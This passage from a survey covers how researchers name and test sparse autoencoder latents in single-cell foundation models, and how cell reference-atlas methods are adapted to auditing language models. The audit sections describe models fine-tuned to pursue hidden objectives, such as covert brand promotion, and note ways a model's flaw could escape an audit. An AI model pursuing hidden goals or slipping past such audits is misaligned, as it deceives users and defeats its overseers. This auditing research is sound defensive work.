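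### Latents that biologists can check

Nobody has an independent list of what a language model should have learned, so even a well-tested label is hard to check against the truth. Labels are easier to check in models trained on cells, because decades of experiments have shown which genes work together. These single-cell foundation models are neural networks that learn from tens of millions of cells, usually by predicting some of a cell's genes from the others. Genes serve as the tokens and cells as the texts.

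*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) built catalogues for two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT. TopK SAEs at every layer gave 82,525 live latents for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. These counts mostly reflect the chosen dictionary sizes, such as 4,608 latents in each of Geneformer's 18 layers, and don't measure how many biological concepts the models contain.

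To name a latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and searched five databases for sets of related genes that contained more of these 20 than chance would explain. Suppose there are 10,000 genes and a database lists 100 of them under "cell division". By chance, a latent's top 20 would include 0.2 of these on average, and the probability of including four or more is about 1 in 25,000. But with 5,000 gene sets of this size to try, roughly one latent in five would match some set that well by chance, so Kendiukhov corrected for the number of comparisons.

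After this correction, 52.4% of Geneformer's latents and 31.0% of scGPT's had at least one match. The matched latents covered familiar processes such as DNA replication, protein production and immune signalling. Latents that were often active together formed 141 groups with recognisable themes in Geneformer and 76 in scGPT. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, an independent study of another model, found matches for about 64% of SAE latents, compared with about 34% when it used the raw activations. SAEs therefore seem to reveal biological knowledge that is hard to see in individual activation values.

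Geneformer's matched latents had nearly eight matching database terms each on average, so someone still had to choose a name from among them. The atlas calls latent 3,717 in the first layer "cell cycle". *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) calls the latent with the same number and layer "DNA repair". Both names are reasonable, since dividing cells also copy and repair their DNA, but a reader who searched a shared catalogue for one name could miss the entry under the other.

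Names taken from databases can also be more specific than the evidence supports. One prominent latent is labelled "herpes simplex infection", although the activations came from a leukaemia cell line in an experiment unrelated to herpes. The label presumably means only that the latent's top genes overlap with a list compiled for studying the virus.

### Testing names against altered genes

Kendiukhov tested 50 well-annotated Geneformer latents by setting each to zero and measuring how the model's predictions changed. Typically, predictions for genes covered by the latent's annotation changed 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. For one latent, the ratio was 114.5. In scGPT the typical ratio was 0.98, which suggests no specific effect. However, the real activity values had not been saved, so the test gave every gene the same value, and the result is weak evidence for or against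 a specific effect.

Part of Geneformer's result follows from how the latents got their names. Kendiukhov named each latent after the genes where it was most active. Setting a latent to zero directly changes the model only at genes where it was active, so predictions for those genes would tend to change most even if the name meant nothing. A fairer comparison would be between genes in the latent's annotation and genes outside it where the latent was equally active.

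Experiments on real cells provide a more independent test. For one large dataset, biologists turned down individual genes and sequenced the cells. Some of these genes make transcription factors, proteins that control other genes, and a database lists many of their known targets. If Geneformer had learned which factor controls which genes, turning down a factor should change the latents associated with its targets.

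Of 100 altered genes, 92 significantly changed at least one latent, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factors changed latents that matched their known targets. Kendiukhov then retrained the SAEs on a wider range of tissues, which raised the number to 5. None of the original 3 was among them, so the increase seems more likely to be chance than a real improvement.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. A model with some regulatory knowledge could have failed this test, because each altered gene changed only about 2.5 latents on average, there were only 20 cells per gene, and the database covers a fraction of the real targets. But the result, 6%, is far below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the mark for success before judging it.

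*Causal Circuit Tracing* adds a test of the links between latents. Kendiukhov removed one latent at a time and recorded which latents in later layers changed. In the main Geneformer experiment, 52.9% of the links between annotated latents joined two that shared a database term. Some of these links follow textbook sequences, such as one from DNA repair to the machinery that separates chromosomes. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often two random annotated latents share a term, especially since some linked pairs shared more than a hundred terms. The links correctly predicted the direction of change in the gene-knockdown data 56.4% of the time, little better than chance.

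Accurate names for latents therefore did not make the model a reliable guide to cause and effect in cells. Similarly, a latent correctly labelled "medical advice" shows that a language model represents the topic, but not that what the model has learned about medicine is true.

### An expert who did not know the source

In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) used SAEs trained on 592,317 immune cells to study scGPT and scVI, a network that biologists also use to correct batch effects. They asked an immunologist to name 20 latents and 20 neurons from each model, without saying which items were latents and which were neurons.

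To find the genes that a latent responds to, the team took the ten cells that activated it most and, for each one, found the three most similar cells that did not activate it. They then replaced the original cell's gene values one at a time with those from a similar cell and measured how far the latent's activation fell. Replacing the value of a gene that merely accompanies the important ones would make little difference, whereas a simple list of the genes more active in the activating cells would include that gene. In a direct comparison, the genes found this way affected the latents more than genes from the usual marker search did.

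The immunologist could interpret more of the latents than of the neurons, and an automatic search of a gene database gave a similar result. For nearly half of the latents, neither the immunologist nor the search found an interpretation. The exact proportions are uncertain because the study used one expert and 20 latents per model. But unlike the judges in many other studies, the immunologist did not know which method was expected to do better.

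The expert's names and the database's names differed in a revealing way:

| Some of the top genes | Expert's name | Database's name |
|---|---|---|
| *SPRR2A*, *SPRR1A*, *KRT13*, *KRT16* | Final maturation of hardened surface tissue | Keratinocyte differentiation |
| *CD74*, *CCR7*, *TNF*, *CD86* | Activated antigen-presenting cells | Activation of the NF-κB signalling pathway |
| *GZMB*, *CD74*, *HLA-DRA* | Plasmacytoid dendritic cells | Activation of the immune response |

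For the first latent, the two names are nearly the same. For the others, the expert named a kind of cell, while the database search returned a process because the team had searched a list that contains only processes. This can lose a lot of detail, because the database name for the third latent, "activation of the immune response", could apply to a great many latents in immune cells.

The expert also had to overlook some of the second latent's top ten genes, including a haemoglobin gene and the gene for albumin, a protein made mainly by the liver. RNA leaking from damaged cells is a plausible explanation for their presence, although Claye and colleagues did not test it. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports latents for technical signals as well as biological ones in three such models. A database of biological processes has no entry for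 sample damage, so a latent that represents it will either stay unnamed or receive a misleading biological name.

### Names that favour what is already known

Claye and colleagues call this general problem the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Their database listed no process for 270 of the 1,200 genes that scGPT received, or for 5,113 of the 8,000 that scVI received. A latent that depends mainly on those genes cannot get a correct name from the database, even if it has a clear meaning within the model.

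The bias grows if researchers then study only the latents that have names. Kendiukhov first traced the effects of 30 well-annotated latents per layer. Kendiukhov (2026), *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, extends the analysis to all 4,065 sufficiently active latents in one layer. Of the 20 latents with the most effects on later layers, 8 had no annotation, and the earlier selection would have excluded all of them. Having a name was a poor guide to how much a latent mattered, since unnamed latents made up a similar share of these 20 (40%) and of all the latents in the layer (about 46%).

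The exhaustive study also shows a limit to testing names one latent at a time. When Kendiukhov removed three latents from the same biological pathway together, the effect was only about 59% of the sum of their separate effects, because those effects overlapped. In such cases, one name for the whole group may be more accurate.

Language models can label things that no curator has listed, because they do not need a fixed database. But an explainer is still biased towards descriptions it has seen before, as GPT-4 did better with markers from the literature. When labelling a language model's latents, it could give a familiar human category in place of a distinction that only the model makes. For example, it could easily have labelled Bricken and colleagues' third base64 latent just "base64".

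Simulated data can help because researchers know the right answer. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) uses simulations to test how well SAEs recover the variables that generated the data. To test the naming in a similar way, researchers could delete a well-understood process, such as the response to lack of oxygen, from the databases and name all the latents again. A good procedure would leave the affected latents unnamed. If the procedure confidently gave them the nearest remaining name, its names for truly unfamiliar latents would also be suspect.

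## Placing a new sample or model on an existing reference

Naming entries and testing the names takes so much work that few laboratories would want to repeat it for every new sample. Biologists avoid this with reference mapping, which gives each new cell the label of similar cells in a finished atlas. The alternative, merging the new cells with the old ones and clustering everything again, requires the data from every earlier study, can take hours, and can change how the old cells are grouped, so their names may no longer fit.

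### How a new cell gets its label

Symphony, which Kang, Nathan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Efficient and precise single-cell reference atlas mapping with Symphony*, builds on Harmony and its soft clusters. It summarises an atlas by each gene's average and spread, the weights of the principal components, the centres of the clusters and a few other statistics. Mapping then takes three steps:

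1. Symphony scales the new cell's gene counts with the atlas's averages and spreads, and turns them into coordinates with the atlas's weights.
2. It assigns the cell to soft clusters according to its distance from their centres.
3. Within each cluster, it estimates how far technical differences have shifted the new batch, and subtracts the shift.

None of the atlas cells move. A simple classifier then finds the five atlas cells nearest to the new one and gives it their most common label. If four of the five are monocytes, the new cell is labelled a monocyte with 80% confidence. Kang and colleagues needed 86 minutes to build an atlas of 500,000 cells, but only about a second to map 10,000 new cells onto it.

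scArches, from Lotfollahi, Naghipourfar and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping single-cell data to reference atlases by transfer learning*, starts from a trained neural network such as scVI. A new laboratory has no batch label in the finished network, so scArches adds one. The first layer then computes

max(0, W_x x + W_s s + W_n n)

where x is the cell's gene activity, s is the label for the original batches, n is the label for the new one, and each W is a table of weights. scArches freezes the whole network except W_n and its counterpart in the part that predicts the counts. For an atlas cell n is zero, so its position cannot change. For new cells, the last term adds the same numbers to every cell in the batch. That can shift the batch as a whole, but gives it little scope to rearrange the cells within it. In tests on mouse brain cells, training these few weights worked about as well as retraining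 the full network, which has at least 10,000 times as many.

Azimuth uses a method that Hao, Hao and colleagues (2021) described in *Integrated analysis of multimodal single-cell data*. Their atlas of 211,000 blood cells records up to 228 surface proteins as well as RNA, because some kinds of T cell are hard to tell apart by RNA alone. They built a neighbour graph from both measurements, then looked for the mixtures of genes that best reproduced it. A laboratory that has measured only RNA can use those mixtures to place its cells on the atlas. The software pairs new cells with atlas cells that are their mutual nearest neighbours, and uses the pairs to transfer labels from the atlas to the new cells.

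When Hao and colleagues mapped blood cells from a COVID-19 study this way, they divided the T cells into 12 groups, whereas the original study had found six clusters. One of the 12, MAIT cells, was less common in the patients, and protein measurements on a larger set of samples confirmed the difference. According to HuBMAP, the consortium that hosts Azimuth, a single classifier covering 23 tissues and 380 cell types has since replaced Azimuth's separate web applications for each organ.

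### Known types and unseen types

| Method | New cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symphony | Blood cells of nine known types | 97.5% labelled correctly |
| Symphony | Mouse pancreas cells on a human atlas | 91% labelled correctly |
| Symphony | Fetal liver cells, atlas of 27 types | 85% labelled correctly |
| scArches | Cells from 24 mouse tissues, atlas of 155 types | About 84% labelled correctly |
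| Symphony | Non-immune cells on an atlas of immune cells | AUROC of 0.997 for flagging them |
| Symphony | Kupffer cells on an atlas without them | AUROC of 0.633 for flagging them |

Accuracy on known types falls as the labels become finer. In the fetal liver sample, 15% of the labels were wrong even though the cells came from donors already in the atlas. Labels also depend on the software. Hao and colleagues mapped 53,099 blood cells with their own method and with scArches, and the two methods gave different labels to 32.9% of the cells. Protein measurements that neither method had used supported Hao and colleagues' method in 73.8% of those cases.

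When the atlas lacks a cell's type, Symphony usually places the cell among the most similar type the atlas has. Kupffer cells, which are macrophages that live in the liver, landed among a closely related group of monocytes and macrophages. A cell surrounded by that group would get the group's label with 100% confidence, because the vote among neighbours measures whether they agree with each other, not whether the cell resembles them.

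Kang and colleagues therefore also measure how far a new cell lies from the atlas's clusters, using the Mahalanobis distance. In one dimension this is

|x − μ| / σ

where μ is the cluster's centre and σ its spread, so a cell 4 units from the centre is unremarkable if σ is 4 but suspicious if σ is 1. In many dimensions, the formula also allows for directions in which the cluster is wider.

This distance easily flagged fibroblasts and liver cells as foreign to an atlas of immune cells. For single Kupffer cells it was little better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.633), but scoring whole clusters of new cells raised the AUROC to 0.963. Averaging probably explains much of the improvement. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.633 corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation. The average of 100 cells varies a tenth as much as a single cell, so the same shift becomes nearly five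 standard deviations. However, the analyst has to cluster the new cells first, and a handful of rare cells may not form a cluster.

In tests of scArches, cell types missing from the reference often stayed separate from the other types. Lotfollahi and colleagues removed all the alpha cells from a pancreas atlas, and the alpha cells in the new data formed their own cluster. Natural killer cells also formed their own cluster, separate from the very similar natural killer T cells. But cell types that made up less than about 0.5% of the data sometimes blended into others. When scArches labels new cells, it marks a cell "unknown" if its uncertainty is above 50%. In a test with a mouse atlas that had no trachea cells, most of the new trachea cells had high uncertainty, as did most of the mislabeled cells.

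High uncertainty does not always mean a new cell type. In *ArchMap is a web-based platform for reference-based analysis of single-cell datasets*, Lotfollahi, Bright and colleagues (2026) mapped cells from patients with pulmonary fibrosis onto the healthy lung atlas, and 8.99% were classified as unknown. Uncertainty was higher among diseased fibroblasts, but the researchers warn that damaged cells and leftover batch effects also raise it, and they advise checking the genes by hand.

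A forced match can also be informative. Kang and colleagues mapped a kidney cancer onto an atlas of healthy fetal kidney, which contains no tumour cells. Most of the tumour cells matched proximal tubule cells and their precursors, consistent with biologists' existing view that this cancer arises from the proximal tubule. The label therefore pointed to the tumour's origin even though the distance scores showed that the match was poor.

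### A dictionary built from a panel of models

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, adapt reference mapping to language models. They train one dictionary on a panel of k models, label its latents once, and then attach new models to it. For each piece of text, a shared encoder E takes the activations of all the panel models, h₁ to h_k, and computes a single list of latent strengths:

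z = BatchTopK(E(h₁, …, h_k))

Each model has its own decoder, Dᵢ, and training minimises the sum of the unexplained fractions:

Loss = Σ FVU(hᵢ, Dᵢz)

To attach a new model, an auditor runs it and the whole panel on the same text. With the dictionary frozen, the auditor fits only a decoder for the new model, D*, to minimise

FVU(h*, D*z)

where h* is the new model's activation. This is an ordinary linear regression, and in one of the audits about 52,600 tokens were enough for it. D* contains one direction for each labelled latent, and a longer direction suggests that the new model uses that latent more.

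The auditor then subtracts what the atlas explains,

r = h* − D*z

and trains a second, smaller dictionary on the remainder, r. Wu and Che call this the residual channel, and treat its latents as things the panel does not cover. It is a more ambitious version of the "unknown" label for cells, because it tries to sort the unknown material into entries that somebody can name.

In reference mapping for cells, a new cell's own genes determine its position on the reference, whereas z comes entirely from the panel. An active latent for bridges therefore shows how the panel models represent the text. The new model affects the result only through D*, which averages over many texts. SharedSAE instead trains an encoder for each added model, so the latents reflect that model's own activations.

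### Holding out Mistral and Qwen

Wu and Che used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained two atlases with 65,536 latents each, one on every model except Mistral and the other on every model except Qwen. They then attached the missing model to each atlas.

To judge the fit, they replaced the model's activations with the atlas's reconstruction and measured the change in its predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

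KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the probability the model originally gave each possible next token, and q is the probability after the replacement. A KL of 0 means no change. At 0.43, the tokens the model would have written typically become about 1.5 times less likely, and at 1.25, about 3.5 times less likely.

| Model | FVU as a panel member | FVU when held out | KL when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
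| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.25 |

Mistral's predictions changed about as much as those of OLMo 2, which had a KL of 0.44 although it was in the panel. Qwen fitted much worse when it was left out than when it was included, where its KL was only about 0.18. Wu and Che therefore attribute the difference to its exclusion and interpret the poor fit as a measure of how much of Qwen lies outside the other four models.

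The residual contains ordinary reconstruction error as well as foreign material. Even as a panel member, Qwen had 53% of its variance unexplained, so most of the 73% left unexplained when it was held out may be this kind of error. For Mistral, the shares were 35% and 59%. The few enormous values in Qwen's activations were also especially hard to reconstruct, so some of its poor fit may have nothing to do with concepts.

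The atlas's labelled latents can be used to change how attached models behave. Wu and Che selected up to ten latents connected with refusing requests and strengthened the matching directions in the attached models. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

### Finding planted objectives

To create a test with a known answer, Wu and Che gave each of the two models three hidden objectives by fine-tuning a small set of extra weights. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's astronomy, and to slip in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They fitted D* on neutral text and trained the second dictionary on answers with and without the objective. They then ranked the second dictionary's latents by how much more active they were on the answers that showed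 the objective.

A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three random seeds for each model. On Mistral, Wu and Che also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder. The best relevant latent ranked 12th on average in the SAE and 9th in the crosscoder. They did not repeat this comparison on Qwen.

All three objectives are synthetic, and training a model to praise one dessert probably leaves changes that are easier to detect than those from an objective that arises by accident. The ranking also requires answers sorted by whether the model pursues the objective, and an auditor who has these already knows roughly what is wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can locate a suspected objective inside the model, which is easier than discovering one that nobody suspects.

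It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the atlas. For the dessert brand, the second dictionary trained on about 17,000 tokens of relevant answers. Each baseline trained on 400 million tokens, most of which must have been about something else unless the team repeated the same answers thousands of times. A small dictionary trained mainly on dessert advertising would likely learn a latent for it even without the atlas. Training an ordinary SAE on the same 17,000 tokens, without first subtracting the atlas's reconstruction, would show whether the advantage comes from the atlas or from the narrower training data.

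Wu and Che next suppressed the six most relevant directions while the models wrote. As they increased the strength of the suppression, expression of the planted objectives fell from 100% to 59%, then 5%, then 0%. On unrelated prompts, expression was 0% both with and without suppression, so this result does not show whether suppression damaged the answers in other ways. Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic.

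Their other finding, which had no planted answer, was a cluster of latents in Qwen's residual about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting public order above individual rights. Suppressing this cluster reduced Qwen's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and its law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. Answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather hardly changed. An automated rubric scored the answers, and each set had only 20 prompts.

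### Rotating a model onto one labelled dictionary

Puri and colleagues need only one reference model for Atlas-Alignment. Their atlas is a labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents. They run the same 500,000 short texts through Gemma and the new model and record the strongest response of each latent, and of each number in the new model's activation, to each text. They then look for the table T that minimises

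‖A_new − A_atlas Tᵀ‖², with TTᵀ = I

where the two A's hold the responses. The condition allows T to rotate or reflect the atlas's space but not to stretch it.

Suppose the atlas has one latent for chess and one for dreams. A text about chess gives (1, 0) in the atlas and (0.6, 0.8) in the new model, while a text about dreams gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Rotating the atlas vectors by about 53 degrees matches them to the new model's, so the new model's direction for chess must be (0.6, 0.8). This finds the direction without anyone having to label texts about chess. Real atlases have more latents than the model has dimensions, so the match is only approximate.

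Puri and colleagues tested GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They translated 100 random atlas latents into each model and checked whether each resulting direction ranked texts as the original latent did. Average precision, which is calculated like the purity score for labels, was 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.046 for random ranking. The translated directions rank texts far better than chance, but many of the texts near the top of a typical ranking do not belong there.

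A second test gave much better results, but on easy cases. For 454 neurons in one layer of Llama, Puri and colleagues had a language model write texts from each neuron's description, passed the texts through the atlas and translated the result back. They had kept only neurons with reliable descriptions whose texts activated them more strongly than any other neuron. The correct neuron almost always came first, with a mean reciprocal rank (1 for first place, ½ for second) of 0.97. In a test of steering, translated directions scored an average of 5.6 points lower on a 100-point scale than directions made from labelled examples in Llama itself.

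Restricting T to a rotation mattered. Unrestricted linear regression, which can also stretch the space, did well at finding neurons with 10,000 texts but almost completely failed with 500,000, while the rotation kept improving.

Atlas-Alignment has no residual channel, so if the new model has a concept that Gemma's dictionary lacks, a search can only return the nearest labels, much as Symphony placed Kupffer cells among other macrophages. The difference between A_new and its reconstruction could serve as a warning of this, but Puri and colleagues do not use it that way. Their method suits an auditor who wants to find a known concept with few resources, while Wu and Che's is better for looking for unfamiliar ones.

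### What counts as normal

"Unfamiliar" means unfamiliar to the reference. When the reference consists of healthy donors, doctors have usually judged their health without using the sequencing data, based on things like symptoms and medical history. A poor match therefore has some connection with disease, although it may also reflect a donor's age or ancestry. The Satija Lab, which develops Azimuth, left cancer out of the classifier's training data and expects diseased cells to get the label of the most similar normal type. Researchers can then compare diseased and healthy cells of that type.

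A reference labelled healthy can include cells affected by disease. In Lotfollahi and colleagues' COVID-19 analysis, the lung tissue labelled normal included a group of activated macrophages from a single donor, apparently a patient with a lung tumour. Similar cells from a new patient could match that group and look normal.

A panel of available models has no equivalent of the medical history. Wu and Che chose their five models because they were open, similar in size and from different developers. Nobody had certified that the models were free of hidden flaws. If all the panel models flatter their users, the dictionary will contain latents for flattery, so the new model's flattery will be easy to reconstruct and will not appear in the residual. But a harmless skill that the panel lacks, such as fluency in a rare language, will fill the residual with new latents. Wu and Che acknowledge that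 whatever all the panel models share is treated as normal.

A trait may enter the reference even if only one panel model has it, because the dictionary can assign a latent to that trait if doing so reduces the loss enough. If 20% of models had some flaw, a random panel of four would include at least one model with it 59% of the time. But models are not independent draws, since developers train them on much of the same web text and sometimes on one another's output, so four models may be more like four siblings than four unrelated donors. The atlas records how strongly each model uses each latent, so an auditor can check whether a "normal" latent depends on a single panel model.

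A flaw can also disappear from the residual even when no panel model has it. Suppose the new model advertises a brand whenever it encounters desserts. Its activation is then s(d + a), where s is the strength of the dessert concept, d is its direction and a is the direction for advertising. The panel has a latent for desserts, also with strength s. If the text used to fit D* mentions desserts often enough, the regression will give that latent the direction d + a, leaving nothing in the residual. Wu and Che reduced this risk by fitting D* on neutral text, but even neutral text can contain recipes. If an auditor has an earlier version of the model, fitting D* on that version would be safer, much as a biologist would prefer to estimate a batch effect from healthy controls rather than from patients.

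The political finding about Qwen may depend heavily on which models are in the panel. The four reference models all came from Western developers, and Wu and Che expect that the cluster might no longer appear if the panel included models closer to Qwen. Repeating the audit with another Chinese model in the panel would test this. If the cluster disappeared, Qwen would probably share it with that model. If it remained, it would more likely be particular to Qwen. Neither result would show whether the framing is acceptable.

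Wu and Che also suggest using a panel of models vetted for safety, which is closer to a set of healthy donors. If a new model used a safety-related latent only weakly, that could then indicate a missing safeguard, and residual latents would be a priority for review. But the vetting would rely mostly on behavioural tests, so a flaw that the tests missed in every panel member would become part of the standard.

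Biologists can also map new cells onto atlases that include labelled diseases, which lets them identify a disease rather than only notice that the cells are unusual. Auditors could similarly add models with deliberately trained flaws to a panel and label the latents those flaws produce. A new model that used one of these latents strongly would match a documented flaw, even if every other model in the panel had the same flaw.

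## Shared standards and who maintains them

If several groups of auditors add models to one panel, they have to describe those models the same way, or nobody can tell which entries are comparable. Biologists faced this problem with cells and dealt with much of it by agreeing on what each laboratory must record, building a common vocabulary, and paying people to maintain both.

### What a contributor has to record

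A laboratory that wants its cells in an organ atlas has to submit metadata along with its counts. According to the Human Cell Atlas's *Data Ingestion Instructions* (2025), atlas makers use the metadata to decide which datasets to include and to explain batch effects.

The Human Cell Atlas asks contributors whether each sample's donor was a surgical patient or had died, how the sample was taken, and whether the tissue was healthy, diseased or next to diseased tissue. For each label, its *Cell Annotation Metadata* requires a full name and the reason for choosing it. Contributors must also state whether a matching term exists in the Cell Ontology, a standard vocabulary of cell types, and give its identifier.

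CELLxGENE, a public database of more than 1,000 single-cell datasets, has similar rules. Its schema lists the required fields and the values allowed in each. Under the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Cross Modality Schema*, software must check the required metadata, and contributors must use identifiers from named vocabularies instead of their own wording. The *CELLxGENE Schema* guide from ASAP, a Swiss data-analysis site, lists the laboratory method among the fields a curator must fill in. If a vocabulary lacks a suitable term, contributors can ask its editors to add one.

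Software can check that a field contains an allowed value, but not that the value is useful. The Cell Annotation Platform, a website where biologists publish cell labels, asks for evidence so that others can see where a label came from, as its *cell annotation metadata terms* explain. Yet on its page for *The Human Neural Organoid Atlas*, the entry for neurons has the correct identifier, CL:0000540, but lists "unknown" for both synonyms and marker gene evidence.

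### A permanent number for each cell type

The Cell Ontology dates from 2004. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and who uses it. Each term has a permanent identifier, a definition with references, and a list of synonyms. For example, CL:0002063 is the pulmonary alveolar type 2 cell, which produces the fluid that coats the lung's air sacs. A search for its older name, "type II pneumocyte", finds the same entry. Because the identifier is permanent, editors can change a name when usage changes without breaking the link to existing data.

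"Is a" relations connect the terms. A term can have more than one parent. A type 2 cell, for example, is both an alveolar epithelial cell and a cuboidal epithelial cell. These relations make data easier to find. A search for human T cells in CELLxGENE can return data that laboratories labelled with any of more than 60 narrower terms. The relations also let contributors who are unsure of a cell's exact type choose a broader term that is less informative but still correct.

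Software can use the relations to catch mistakes. An earlier version of the ontology placed taste receptor cells in the tongue, but insects have these cells and don't have tongues. Editors now record which animals have a given cell type, and a program flags any statement that conflicts with those records.

### From cluster i5 to the rosehip neuron

A new cluster has no place in the ontology at first. In *Cell type discovery using single-cell transcriptomics*, Aevermann, Novotny and colleagues (2018) worked with 16 clusters of cells from the outer layers of a region of the human cortex. Eleven were inhibitory neurons, numbered i1 to i11, and names like "i5" had no meaning outside that study.

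To define i5, researchers looked for the smallest set of genes that would distinguish it from the other clusters. They trained many decision trees to separate i5 from the rest, ranked the genes by how useful they were to the trees, and added genes from the top of the list until accuracy stopped improving. This left three genes, *KIT*, *NTNG1* and *POU6F2*. The definition combined these genes with a broader cell type, the species and the place in the brain. Researchers had also matched the cluster to a neuron with a distinctive shape, so it received a more memorable name, the rosehip neuron.

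A later study of the same brain region called the rosehip neuron "Inh L1-4 LAMP5 LCP2". Neither gene in that name appears in the definition of i5, so a reader comparing the two papers could easily miss that they describe the same cells. *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (Miller, Gouwens and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving every cluster a permanent accession number, built from a date and a counter. The cluster keeps the name its discoverers gave it and can have any number of additional names, such as "Rosehip", as well as one aligned name shared with matching clusters in other studies. The table shows this for a rare neuron with unusually long connections.

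| Species | Accession number | Name in the study | Aligned name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | CS201912131_40 | Inh L1-6 SST NPY | Sst Chodl |
| Marmoset | CS201912132_1 | Inh SST NPY | Sst Chodl |
| Mouse | CS202002013_28 | Sst Chodl | Sst Chodl |

The aligned name can stay blank. In a human dataset based on chemical marks on DNA, these neurons shared a cluster with several related types. Miller and colleagues gave that cluster no aligned name and instead listed the RNA clusters it overlapped with.

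Aevermann and colleagues planned to keep definitions like that of i5 in a provisional extension of the Cell Ontology. Editors would promote a term to the main ontology once several lines of evidence supported it. In *Brain Data Standards*, Tan, Kir and colleagues (2023) built part of this extension, covering 555 cell types in the motor cortex of humans, mice and marmosets. They defined each type by a link to a cluster in a published dataset and listed its marker genes separately, with a score for their accuracy.

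The formal definition leaves out the markers for a good reason. Suppose 10,000 cells have a certain set of markers and 98% of them belong to the expected type. The other 200 could include every member of some rare type, which software would misclassify if the markers were part of the definition.

Editors now accept a cluster-based type into the main ontology only if it comes from an atlas that combines several sources, or if several independent atlases support it. They also want the relevant research community to have agreed on the reference data, usually through a body such as the Human Cell Atlas, and they look for evidence beyond RNA.

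The mouse Lugaro cell, a neuron of the cerebellum, shows how editors connect a cluster to a term. Biologists already knew the cell from older methods. The editors used a language model to search for papers that linked it to gene-activity data, found the matching cells in the mouse brain atlas, and checked that they were in the right place. The cell now has the identifier CL:4301575. Its definition can still change, and the Cell Ontology's release notes for November 2025 list a new one beside the old one.

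### Organ tables and regular releases

The Human Reference Atlas arranges similar information by organ. In *Human BioMolecular Atlas Program (HuBMAP)*, Börner, Blood and colleagues (2025) explain that experts on each organ fill in a table linking the organ's anatomical structures to the cell types found there, and the cell types to the genes, proteins or other molecules that identify them. A simplified row for the lung might contain the alveolar epithelium, the type 2 cell and the gene *SFTPC*. The makers check the entries against existing vocabularies, including the Cell Ontology, and request any missing terms. Version 2.0 had 33 tables, covering 4,499 anatomical structures, 1,195 cell types and 2,089 identifying molecules.

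A working group with members from more than 20 consortia meets monthly and publishes a new version every six months. The Cell Ontology's editors used to publish one or two versions a year and now publish about one a month. Each version has its own permanent address, so researchers can cite the exact version they used.

A small change to an ontology can have wide effects. The Cell Ontology once classified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as a kind of epithelial cell. Most biologists treat the two as distinct, so the editors separated them, and the software then reclassified more than 40 cell types. A search for epithelial cells could give different results after the change, even on the same data.

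Experts also meet in person to settle names. At a workshop on the breast atlas, they grouped clusters that studies had named differently and agreed on one label for each group.

### Slow agreement and uneven funding

The Cell Ontology had 2,199 cell types in December 2017 and 3,228 terms in December 2025, an increase of about 130 a year. The mouse brain atlas of Yao and colleagues alone has 5,322 clusters, which would take about 40 years to add at that pace. Many of these clusters don't need their own term, and software can now generate entries from a template, but the generated entries are not always easy to use. Ontobee's list of Cell Ontology terms includes "ABC NN_1 Cubn arachnoid barrier cell (Mmus)", which few people would think to search for.

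Editors speed up the work by using language models to draft definitions and another program to check each statement against the cited papers. In a pilot with 689 statements, the checker's precision and recall were both above 0.9. Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues still insist on expert review, citing evidence that people who know less about a subject are more likely to accept a wrong definition.

Some names no longer fit all the cells they describe. Biologists first used "L4 IT" for certain neurons in layer 4 of the cortex, but have since applied it to similar neurons in regions that have no layer 4. Editors could call these neurons "L4 IT-like", which is more accurate but not what biologists write, or keep the familiar name and note the exceptions.

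Standards also change after people have started using them. HuBMAP's *RNAseq* metadata form is in its fifth version, and some older datasets still contain fields that the current version has dropped. Entire vocabularies can become redundant. The OBO Foundry, which coordinates biomedical vocabularies, has retired NIF Cell and directs its users to the Cell Ontology.

Coordination is harder in a large volunteer project than in a centrally funded one. In *An era of single-cell genomics consortia*, Ando, Kwon and Shin (2020) expected the Human Cell Atlas, which then had more than 1,600 members, to struggle to agree on a single way to build its atlas. Its money came from many sources, while other projects depended on one funder with a particular interest, an arrangement that favours organs that already have a wealthy sponsor. For example, the US institute for kidney and digestive diseases paid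 for two projects that covered the kidney, and the philanthropist Paul Allen paid for a brain atlas.

The Cell Ontology's coverage also reflects the history of biology. In 2017, more than a quarter of its cell types belonged to the blood and immune system, where biologists had been defining cells by their surface proteins for decades.

### What interpretability researchers share in 2026

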